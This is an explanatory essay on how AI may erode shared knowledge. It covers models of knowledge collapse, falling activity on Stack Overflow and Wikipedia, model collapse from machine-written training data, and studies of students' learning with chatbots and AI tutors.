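Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated the objection in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of precision to general knowledge (X) in every period, without any human effort. X can no longer fall to zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it. They present this as evidence that their main results are robust.

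In the worked example, though, even a small contribution from AI changes the outcome a great deal. Suppose AI adds 1 unit of precision per period, about a fifteenth of what people contributed before AI. With an accuracy of 3, X now settles at about 2.8 instead of zero. People succeed 86% of the time, nearly as often as they did without AI, with hardly any effort. Their welfare rises from 0.79 to 0.86, even though the erosion that Acemoglu and colleagues describe still takes place.

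The risk of knowledge collapse depends largely on whether AI can learn about things that are changing. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI can generate real novelty where a computer can verify the result, as in games and formal proofs, but that elsewhere it tends to learn from its own output. Nobody can learn how a new virus spreads from a proof about matrices. AI can also help where results are harder to verify, for example by analysing hospital records, but somebody has to collect the records and notice when they are wrong. The risk is therefore greatest for knowledge that changes quickly and is hard to verify.

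AI might also help people pool what they know. In another extension, the pool grows exponentially with the AI's accuracy. General knowledge still vanishes as accuracy rises without limit, unless the pool grows fast enough. With α = 1.2, each extra unit of accuracy would have to make the pool about 12 times larger. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI can help a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour of her effort adds more to the commons. In the law of motion, this has the same effect as a larger pool, because λ_G and I appear only as a product. The contribution from each hour would therefore have to grow just as fast to prevent general knowledge from vanishing.

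### Experts and apprentices

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for a single period. The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out the people who do most to preserve knowledge. She cites anthropological research that found that, in every human population studied, roughly a third of adult women were past childbearing age and still productive. On that account, grandmothers helped children survive and made passing on culture possible. Robbins sees a similar role for senior doctors, lawyers, engineers and teachers, whose main work is to pass on and correct general knowledge. AI that gives good advice on particular cases doesn't remove their reason for doing this work.

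Robbins points out that such people would have the same mathematical effect as AI that produces general knowledge. They add to X in every period, even when nobody else makes an effort, so it can't fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues cover part of this idea when they say that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic, but their model has no separate group of experts. Robbins wants AI companies and professions to create jobs in which experienced people audit what AI produces and feed their corrections back into it.

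This is a good answer to the claim that knowledge would vanish, but it holds only while there are experts. A surgeon of 65 has good judgement because she spent decades on difficult cases. If AI now handles those cases for her juniors, there may be nobody to replace her. The last experts would retire decades after the drop in effort that caused the shortage, so a profession could look healthy for a long time.

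People in the model live short lives, so they also lack an ordinary reason to study. A 20-year-old who learns how markets work can use the knowledge for the next 45 years, which gives her a private motive to acquire general knowledge. Leaving out this motive makes the model too pessimistic in this respect.

A final extension weakens the link between private and public learning. In the basic model, someone who does half as much work contributes half as much to the commons. But contributions might fall less steeply than effort, for instance if a short forum post conveys most of what an engineer learned, and this makes collapse harder. If contributions fall with the square root of effort, the elasticity has to exceed 8 before collapse is a stable trap. Acemoglu and colleagues introduce the extension as a way to let people choose the direction of their effort, but the strength of the link is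 fixed in advance, so nobody in the model can decide to do more public work because it brings status or pay.

### AI that learns from the people it advises

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, examines how much each person's information counts and leaves out the choice of how much effort to make. It starts from a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person begins with an unbiased but imprecise estimate of some number, then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people she listens to. Eventually everyone agrees. Since all the starting estimates are equally good, the best possible consensus is their simple average.

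When people listen mostly to their own group, they reach a consensus that differs from this average. Suppose a majority is three times as large as a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority makes up 75% of the population, but its starting estimates get about 88% of the weight in the final consensus, so much of what the minority knew is lost.

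An AI system could correct this. In the model, it learns from a weighted average of people's current opinions and gives everyone an answer, which they mix with what they hear from others. A designer could give the minority's opinions extra weight in the training data. But she doesn't know exactly how segregated the society is or how much each group relies on the AI, so she needs weights that improve the consensus across a range of possibilities. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough. If it updates faster than a certain threshold, there are essentially none, because it keeps learning from opinions that it has just influenced, and these already overrepresent the majority. An assistant that searches the web draws on recent opinions, so it is closer to the fast case than one that relies on last year's training data.

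The theorem's test is demanding because the AI has to beat having no AI at every level of segregation in the range and for every combination of reliance levels, from almost none to almost total. With a three-to-one majority, the range has to include societies in which people are more than 60 times as likely to have a link within their own group as outside it, though Acemoglu and colleagues say this condition only simplifies the proof. The result therefore shows that a designer can't be sure of helping when she knows little about how people will use her system, not that fast-updating AI harms any particular society.

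When both groups rely on the AI equally and only a little, giving the minority more than half of the training weight improves the consensus only if segregation is moderate, and can otherwise make it worse. In a well-mixed society the extra weight overcorrects, and in a very segregated one too little information crosses between the groups to keep the AI in check.

The paper also compares one global system with several local ones, each of which specialises in a topic and learns only from people with first-hand knowledge of it. The local systems always do better than no AI, and replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each local system already knows whom to learn from, when finding out who has first-hand knowledge is often the hard part. But it does explain what a town loses when its water-board reporter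 leaves and residents ask a general assistant instead. The assistant has far more information, but it doesn't give extra weight to the one person who attended the meetings.

### What researchers would have to measure

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models individual minds rather than a shared stock of knowledge. It tracks a person's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems and her accumulated knowledge, which support each other. Suppose AI weakens her reasoning but helps her turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the damage, both end up below their normal level. If the help is more than 1.89 times as large as the damage, both end up above it. In between, she knows more than normal but reasons less well. With other settings, the stable state disappears once AI becomes capable enough.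 Jolakoski and colleagues chose the strength of AI's effects instead of estimating it from data, so their model can't predict which outcome is likely.

The knowledge-collapse model has the same gap, and Kallel and El Louadi propose a way to start filling it. Because different teams, companies and regions get AI assistants at different times, researchers could compare how much documentation, shared code, public explanation and other public knowledge each contributes before and after getting them. They should separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, because Kallel and El Louadi think the second group matters more for collapse.

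Such a study would measure how public contributions respond to AI, which is not the same as the elasticity in the model. It would also capture only the first few years, while collapse depends on how people behave once schools, employers and habits have adapted. But it could test the fairly specific prediction that contributions should fall where people learn only to finish a task and hold steady where licences or reputations depend on real understanding. It would count against the theory if contributions fell equally everywhere or not at all, or if people used the time they saved to work on harder problems in public.

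Kallel and El Louadi add the prediction that AI's advice will become less accurate in fields where shared knowledge has shrunk. This follows from their simplified version of the model, in which AI depends on the same stock of knowledge as people. In the original, the AI's accuracy never changes, and its advice loses value only because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply it. Advice that stayed accurate for decades in those fields would therefore count against their version but not against the original.

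They sketch three futures: a "cognitive renaissance" in which AI and redirected human effort enlarge the commons, a stagnation in which people get more done while the commons slowly shrinks, and a collapse limited to fields where effort is very elastic. They decline to put probabilities on these until someone has measured how effort responds. Activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia has fallen since ChatGPT appeared, which fits the last two futures. But some of the missing reasoning may have moved into private chats and company wikis, where strangers can't learn from it.

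## Stack Overflow and Wikipedia after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and Wikipedia are two of the largest knowledge commons built by volunteers. Both publish detailed records of their activity, so they are good places to check whether people share less once they can get answers privately from AI. New questions on Stack Overflow have almost stopped. Wikipedia has lost readers and editors much more slowly, and it is less clear how much of that loss AI caused.

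### One crash, solved in public and in private

Suppose a programmer updates a tool that handles dates, and her program starts to crash. In 2019 she posts the error message and her code on Stack Overflow. Someone suggests a fix within the hour, a second person comments that it fails on Windows, and a third adds a version that works everywhere. Readers vote the best answer to the top. Search engines send thousands of people with the same crash to the page, and AI companies train their models on it.

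In 2026, a programmer pastes an error message into a chatbot. It suggests two fixes that don't work and one that does, and within five minutes she is back at work. The AI company may keep the conversation and train on it, but its competitors and strangers with a search engine can't see which fix worked. She has no reason to mind, because helping strangers was only a side effect of getting her own program to run, as in the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar.

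The size of the loss depends on whether AI can also solve the problem for the next person. If the chatbot can work out the fix from the tool's manual, a thousand people with the same crash can each get it in five minutes, and a public page would add little. But if the chatbot doesn't know the fix and finding it takes three hours of experiments, a thousand people working privately would spend 3,000 hours finding a fix that one of them could have written up for the rest in twenty minutes.

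Wikipedia edits work similarly. A reader who spots a wrong date can correct it for later readers and for AI systems trained on the article, whereas someone who gets the same wrong date from a chatbot can't directly edit the answer for other users.

### The first six months

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) was the first major measurement of ChatGPT's effect on public knowledge. It compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The data ran from 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 25 weeks after it.

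Their method, *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that changed all the sites equally. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers together) fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in six months, or to 67% of their earlier level. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that posts on the comparison sites fell to 89% of theirs. Dividing 67 by 89 gives 75%, meaning Stack Overflow had 25% fewer posts than it would have had without ChatGPT. That 25% matches the actual estimate for the end of the period. The average reduction over the six months was 15%, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. For questions alone, the average was 10%, which could more easily be due to chance.

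Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard the 25% estimate as a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites were also using ChatGPT. The estimate would be wrong if something else had affected only Stack Overflow that winter. But posts fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, where ChatGPT had the most text to learn from, and a general loss of interest in the site wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

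The share of Stack Overflow posts that readers voted down hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT didn't just remove bad questions. Posts fell by just over a fifth among people who had posted between one and a hundred times before, by about 15% among those with more than a hundred posts, and by only 8% among first-time posters. Another team, using a different method, found a sharp drop among first-time posters.

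Experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a good answer earns less recognition when fewer people read it. If so, the decline reinforces itself, because fewer visitors lead to fewer and slower answers, which give the remaining visitors another reason to ask a chatbot.

### Stack Overflow since 2022

The later figures are far worse than a fall of a quarter. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these counts from the site's own public database:

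| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

People asked fewer than 50 questions a day on Stack Overflow in July 2026, down from nearly 6,700 at the peak in March 2014. The true fall is probably steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete the old ones.

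Stack Overflow was declining well before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* reports that criticism of the site's moderation grew from 2018, and that newcomers struggled to post a question that moderators wouldn't immediately close. Research cited by PPC Land found that 49% of a sample of new users' posts were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. Experts were leaving too, at least on a sister site for developers using the Ethereum blockchain. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the most highly rated users there wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022.

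These older problems explain only a small part of what followed. The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022. If it had kept falling at that rate, people would have asked about a million questions in 2025, nearly ten times as many as they did. A friendlier site might have lost questions to chatbots more slowly, but it is hard to believe that moderation alone drove away nine-tenths of the remaining questions in three years.

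### Easy questions went first

Losing Stack Overflow's questions would matter less if AI had replaced only the routine ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025, focusing on Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics that Stack Overflow had already covered thoroughly, where a model trained on the site should do well.

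Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes how the business researchers Neha Sharma and Simin Li looked at the novelty of questions instead. Users tag each question by topic, and Sharma and Li counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. This looks like a promising start, with machines handling routine problems and people moving on to new ones.

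It didn't last, at least on Stack Overflow, where by July 2026 the whole site received fewer questions in a month than that increase alone. The shares that Han and colleagues report are also easy to misread, because the total was shrinking so fast. As a rough estimate, applying them to the site's monthly counts suggests that basic questions fell from about 37,000 a month in 2022 to 220 in December 2025, and advanced ones from about 17,000 to 1,800. Advanced questions declined more slowly, but still fell by about 90%.

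On the Ethereum site, the number of questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The median time to a first answer rose every year, from 3.35 hours to 12.83, even though the remaining questions did not shift towards topics that had always been harder to get answered. This fits the loop that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues feared.

### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia is harder to study, because people read it for many reasons and its traffic swings with the news. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) therefore compared articles with one another. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time, to write its own versions of 2,206 popular, recently created articles from their titles. Where its version was close to the original, ChatGPT could probably replace the article for many readers. The other articles served as a comparison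 group.

In the year after ChatGPT's release, Wikipedia articles that it could imitate got about 29,000 fewer views a month each than other articles during their first six months. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance. Among older articles, there was no clear effect on edits.

This result is weaker than it sounds because views of the articles that ChatGPT could imitate barely changed. The gap opened because the other articles gained readers. GPT-3.5 would have been worst at imitating articles about unexpected events after September 2021, when its training data ended, and public interest in those events may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. An earlier study found no significant drop in Wikipedia's total activity after ChatGPT's launch. On this evidence, ChatGPT had at most a modest effect on Wikipedia in its first year.

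The clearer losses came later, once search engines began to put AI-written answers above their links. Nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google, according to the Wikimedia Foundation (2026), the charity that runs the encyclopedia. In 2025 it found that human page views over several months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It explains this figure in *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), the Arabic version of its report. In *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, Southern (2026) describes a University of Washington paper which estimated that Google's AI Overviews reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure.

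The decline continued in 2026, but the Foundation no longer gives a percentage. *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) explains that many bots now imitate human readers and that the Foundation has twice improved its methods for detecting them. Because the Foundation deletes detailed logs to protect readers' privacy, it can't apply the latest method to traffic more than 90 days old. Some of the apparent fall in readers is therefore due to better bot detection. But users told the Foundation's researchers that search summaries and chatbots were the main reasons they visited less.

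Readers of smaller languages may have left fastest. *What India still reads* (2026), a post on Diff, Wikimedia's community blog, tracks 29 Wikipedias in Indian languages. By October 2026 their page views were at 46% of the 2019 level, compared with 82% for the English Wikipedia. The fall began in mid-2024, and Google launched AI Overviews in India that August. Better bot detection accounts for part of this drop too, and the public data can't separate its effect from that of AI Overviews. Small Wikipedias have fewer editors to lose, so a shortage of volunteers would probably damage them first.

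### Editors, scrapers and machine-written articles

Marshall Miller, a product director at the Wikimedia Foundation, said in Observer's *At 25, Wikipedia Navigates a Quarter-Life Crisis in the Age of A.I* (2026) that more people than ever may be getting Wikipedia's knowledge, since AI systems pass it on. But he worries that fewer readers on the site will mean fewer editors, because nearly all editors began as readers who noticed something they could fix.

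That supply is shrinking. The Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active editors is still falling, with particularly steep drops in new accounts and in editors of emerging-language Wikipedias. But this trend also predates ChatGPT. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, found that new registrations fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. Its analysis treats AI as having sped up the decline, not as the root cause. A smaller group seems to be doing more of the work, which can continue for years but leaves the encyclopedia more vulnerable when those editors leave.

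According to the Pew Research Center, bots viewed Wikipedia more than 88 billion times in 2025. That is nearly half as many views as people make in an average year. The Wikimedia Foundation pays for the servers, but bot traffic brings it no editors or small donors. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta for large-scale access and slows down some scrapers. Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity have also signed up for paid access. The Foundation wants AI products to link to their sources, and it is trying to bring people directly to its app and website.

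Payments from AI companies can replace the donations Wikipedia loses, but they can't easily replace its volunteers. Keeping an article on a village in Odisha up to date, for example, still takes somebody who knows the village and notices that a bridge has closed. A link under an AI answer might bring that person to the article, if enough readers click on it.

Both sites have also restricted AI-written contributions. Stack Overflow banned them within a week or so of ChatGPT's release. The English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a narrower rule in August 2025, which lets administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if it contains clear signs that nobody checked the AI's text, such as references to works that don't exist. The rule leaves room for editors who use AI and verify the result. But it works only while there are enough volunteers to look up the references, and a fake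 article takes much less time to produce than to check.

### Has the knowledge disappeared or moved?

Programmers also discuss faults on the public project pages of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and in chat groups and company wikis, so a question that nobody asks on Stack Overflow may still be answered elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi warn that a fall in activity on one site can't show whether the commons is shrinking or has moved out of sight.

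*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) tested part of this by following about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub from 2019 to 2025. Before AI coding tools became common, a developer who produced more code in a quarter also tended to review more of other people's code and comment more on their projects. After mid-2022, this link weakened by about 44%. It weakened more for asking questions and fixing bugs, where AI can help directly, than for contact with new people. Among 237 developers who answered a survey, the weakening began around the time each said they had started using AI.

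This counts against the idea that Stack Overflow's discussions moved to GitHub, though not decisively. The link between output and conversation would also weaken if developers talked as much as before but wrote more code with AI's help. Freelancers may behave differently from company employees, who have colleagues to ask.

If the missing answers all survive in private chats, an AI company that trains on those chats can pass one programmer's discovery on to others. But the knowledge belongs to the company, and no stranger can comment that the fix fails on Windows. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that this gives today's leading AI companies an advantage over new ones, which could once learn from the same public pages as everyone else.

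Researchers could test whether shared knowledge is being lost or has only moved by tracking individual problems. They could choose 500 faults that first appeared in software released in a given month and have experts work out the correct fixes. Six months later, they would check how many of the fixes a stranger could find on the open web, and how many the main AI assistants could give without searching it. They could use archived pages to do the same for faults from 2019. If people still published fixes as quickly as in 2019, the discussion has only moved. If the assistants could give fixes that nobody had published, the knowledge has become private. The worrying result would be that neither the web nor the assistants could provide the fix, while many companies each paid someone to find it again. AI companies could help by publishing how often different users bring their assistants the same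 unsolved problem.

Some evidence from programming is reassuring. AI has become far better at writing code since 2022, even though people have nearly stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow. Models can read a tool's manual and source code, run a program and check whether it works, so they depend less on someone having described the problem before. But a model can't run a test to find out how a village festival has changed, so someone who was there has to write it down.

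### When AI learns from AI

As people publish less, AI-written text makes up more of the available training data. That raises the risk of model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024. Kallel and El Louadi describe its main symptom as the progressive loss of the "tails", or rare cases.

Rare subjects disappear first, as a small example shows. Suppose a library has 100 texts. Fifty are about common subjects, and the other fifty each cover a different rare subject, such as an unusual disease. A model learns from the library and writes 100 new texts, picking each text's subject at random in proportion to how often it appeared in the original. Each new text has a 1% chance of covering a particular rare disease, so the chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Around 18 of the 50 rare subjects therefore disappear in the first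 generation. The next model learns only from the new texts, so it can't recover those subjects, and it loses more. After ten generations, only about eight of the fifty are left. Every text might still be fluent and accurate, and a reader interested only in common subjects would not notice the loss.

A rare subject can return after disappearing from one model's output if each new model learns from the original library as well as the latest 100 machine-written texts. The subject still makes up one in 200 of the texts the next model sees, so it has a 39% chance of reappearing in that model's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models in 2024. Performance got worse with each generation when they replaced human data with machine-written data, but not when they kept both.

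That makes a complete collapse unlikely, since AI companies have good reason to keep their old human text. But they may find it harder to tell which new text people wrote. In October 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on a sample of pages from a large public archive and estimated that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles on the web. Detectors make mistakes, and the estimate covers new articles, not everything online or what people read. It also doesn't measure quality, and not all AI-written text is bad.

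An archive also can't contain what nobody knew when people wrote it. Stack Overflow's 24 million existing questions will give future models information about the rare faults of 2015, but they won't help with a fault that first appears in 2027 unless the person who fixes it shares the solution with other people and not just a chatbot.

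## Schools: what students learn when AI does or supports the work

The people who will have to find and share new fixes in the 2030s are at school now, and most of them already use AI for their schoolwork. A teacher sets an essay on the causes of the First World War to make students think about those causes, and nobody needs the essay itself. Cognitive offloading that would be sensible in an office can therefore defeat the purpose of schoolwork. To judge its effect, the teacher has to look at how students perform without AI, not at the quality of their homework.

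### Falling scores, before and after chatbots

The broadest evidence comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs every few years. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it in 2025, and the OECD published the results in September 2026. Across OECD countries, average scores were 28 points lower than in 2015 in reading and 22 points lower in mathematics. Students of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, so the drop in reading equals almost a year and a half of schooling.

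Chatbots can't explain all of this, because students sat the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out. Reading scores fell by about 14 points between 2015 and 2022 and by another 14 between 2022 and 2025. Mathematics scores fell by about 13 points and then 9 over the same periods. So about half of the fall in reading, and about three-fifths of the fall in mathematics, came before ChatGPT. Schleicher (2026), who directs the OECD's education work, writes in *PISA 2025* that tests of nine- and ten-year-olds had foreshadowed most of the falls in reading. Part of the cause probably lies in early childhood.

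The decline in reading scores sped up from about 2 points a year before 2022 to nearly 5 a year afterwards. This is consistent with AI doing harm, but students also spent more time on social networks and reported making less effort on the 2025 test. Science scores hardly changed after 2022.

Students got noticeably worse at the reading skills needed to check an AI's answers, such as evaluating information and combining evidence from several texts. Cases of "hasty reading", in which a student answers quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. In *AI is hurting student test scores*, Joshua Hong (2026) of Fortune describes how this decline could reinforce itself, because weak readers find it harder to notice an AI's mistakes, and students who let AI do their reading get less practice at reading.

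### Science scores by type of AI use

Only 14% of students in OECD countries never used a chatbot for schoolwork. The OECD asked about four uses and adjusted the science scores for family background. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* gives these averages:

| Use of AI | Never or almost never | Every day or almost every day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising assigned reading | 508 | 477 | 31 |
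| Drafting written assignments | 509 | 481 | 28 |
| First research on a new topic | 505 | 486 | 19 |
| "To help me learn" | 499 | 494 | 5 |

The gap is wider where the chatbot does more of the student's work. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) equates the 28-point gap for drafting with roughly a year and a half of teaching. Students who used AI "to help me learn" once or twice a week scored 501, which OECD's *Student school life and beyond* treats as level with non-users.

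These gaps don't prove that AI lowers scores. Students who used a chatbot to help them learn only once or twice a year scored 482, 17 points below those who never did. Using a chatbot twice a year can't set a student back by most of a year's learning, so other differences between the groups must explain this gap, which is nearly as large as some of those in the table. For example, struggling students may turn to AI more often. The OECD could adjust for parents' income and education, but it had no earlier scores for the same students.

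Before adjusting for students' background, daily users who wanted help with learning scored 493 and non-users 489. After the adjustment, non-users scored higher. The pattern also varies between countries. In Canada, students who regularly used AI for drafting scored 29 points lower than non-users, while in Thailand they scored 24 points higher than their classmates.

A rough calculation limits how much of the gap AI could have caused. If half of all students had used AI for drafting and each had lost 20 points as a result, the average science score would have dropped by 10 points after 2022. The average fell by about 3 points, which could be chance. Either AI did much less harm than this assumes, or something else raised science scores.

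About six in ten students said that their lessons had required them to judge the quality of information from AI. Among students who used AI almost every day to help them learn, those who had had such lessons scored 501 and the others 487. Students who had had the lessons scored 5 points higher than the others among weekly users, but 4 points lower among those who never used AI this way. The lessons may help only students who have AI answers to judge. But schools that teach this may be better in other ways, and disadvantaged students get these lessons less often, which could also explain the differences. Across all students, the OECD found no average link between the lessons and science scores after accounting for the background of students and schools. Education ministries could cheaply test whether the lessons help by giving them to schools chosen by lottery.

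### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Experiments assign AI access at random, so struggling students can't sort themselves into one group. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes the best-known experiment, which took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

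In the first half of each session, students practised problems they had already covered in class. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints and withhold answers. In the second half, everyone took an exam without notes, textbook or AI.

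During practice, the GPT Base group did 48% better than the textbook group and the GPT Tutor group did 127% better. In the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group did about the same. If the textbook group had averaged 40 marks out of 100 both times, the results would have looked like this:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook only | 40 | 40 |
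| GPT Base | 59 | 33 |
| GPT Tutor | 91 | 40 |

Students often asked GPT Base for the solution and copied it, whereas they asked GPT Tutor for help or tried their own answers. The students who copied learned less, but students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would also have been misled, because they were higher with GPT Base than with the textbook.

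In the experiment, GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they had done more than twice as well during practice. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports a similar result from a university course on mathematical proof. Students with an AI tool averaged 99.6% on their homework, compared with 96.6% for those without it, but their midterm scores did not differ significantly.

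The Turkish students also spent only a few hours with the chatbots and took each exam straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the GPT Base group would have caught up or fallen further behind.

### Two and a half years of homework

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) looked for longer-term effects in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. They followed 26,811 secondary-school students in a county in central China from September 2022 to June 2025. Hardly any used AI at the start, and about 80% did by the end. They used difference-in-differences to compare students who took up AI with those who never did.

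After six months of AI use, students' homework scores were 18% higher, and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores in monthly exams, which they took without AI, were 20% lower. Scores were 24% lower in high school entrance exams and 18% lower in college entrance exams, and these losses took about two years to reach that size.

Most of the harm was to the 81% of users who seemed to be having AI do their homework. They finished it faster than even the quickest students without AI and still got high marks. Other users spent as long on homework as non-users and did almost as well as them in exams. Their homework marks were higher than non-users', which suggests that they were using AI.

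These losses are large enough to raise doubts. A 20% drop in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations in this data, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 8%. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects makes the scores less spread out, so the same drop equals more standard deviations. Within a single subject, the loss is about half as many standard deviations, which would still put the student in the bottom quarter.

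Students also chose when to start using AI. A teenager who is losing interest in school may stop revising and start copying from a chatbot in the same month, and the method would count all of the damage as an effect of the chatbot. So the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, which may mean students or teachers are adapting.

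Smaller losses appear in American data from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) studied maths problems that students can easily hand to a chatbot. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from such problems fell by 27%. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable decline among Grade 5 students, who are about ten years old.

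AI probably did not simply help the college students learn faster, because the change disappeared when someone supervised them. On later supervised test questions, their odds of a correct answer fell by 25%, which would take a student from 70% correct to about 64%. On unsupervised questions, the odds rose sharply.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in the grades of 138,386 students at an American university and found little sign of it. If students were earning high marks without learning, grades should have risen most in courses that rely on take-home essays and problem sets. The effects they found were small and depended on how they adjusted for the pandemic. However, instructors had been moving away from work that AI can easily do since before ChatGPT, and if instructors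 mark on a curve, grades can stay stable while students learn less. The students never took a common unaided test that could show whether they had learned less.

### Trials in which AI tutors helped

AI tutors look most impressive when compared with human tutors, who are expensive. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people practised for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. AI and human tutoring raised their scores by statistically equivalent amounts, and one AI tutor matched an expert human tutor at about 1/918 of the cost per percentage point gained. But people who want to get into graduate school have a strong reason to learn. The final test also came after a single tutoring session, so it measured only what they had just learned.

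Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi compared AI with human tutors in five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic after help from the AI tutor, and 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 students. Expert tutors also checked every message the AI drafted and revised it if necessary, so the result is stronger evidence for good tutors working with AI than for children using a chatbot alone.

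Ordinary schools have seen smaller gains. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomly chosen students did their remedial maths on Khan Academy, a free learning website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor coaches students instead of giving them answers. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that these students moved up 1.3 places out of 100 in the national rankings per term. Over a school year, the gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations.

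Earlier studies had found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI, so Khanmigo may have added little. One likely reason is that students hardly used it. Nearly all tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question. Withholding answers prevents students from copying them from a chatbot, but many students then ignore it.

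A second trial, with more than 6,000 middle-school students in the same state, built AI help into the exercises to try to solve this. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared maths software with and without AI and tested the students a week later. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Those who also had to master each skill before moving on did slightly better on what they had practised, though the gain was marginally significant. Oreopoulos told the education think tank FutureEd that these were at least hints of some benefit over having no AI.

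AI can also help students by choosing their practice problems. Ten high schools in Taipei ran a five-month programming course in which every student had the same chatbot. For one randomly chosen group, an algorithm picked each problem to suit the student, while the others worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard (Needleman, *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, 2026). *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the personalised group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the certification exam. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The trial didn't test whether the chatbot itself helped, because both groups had it.

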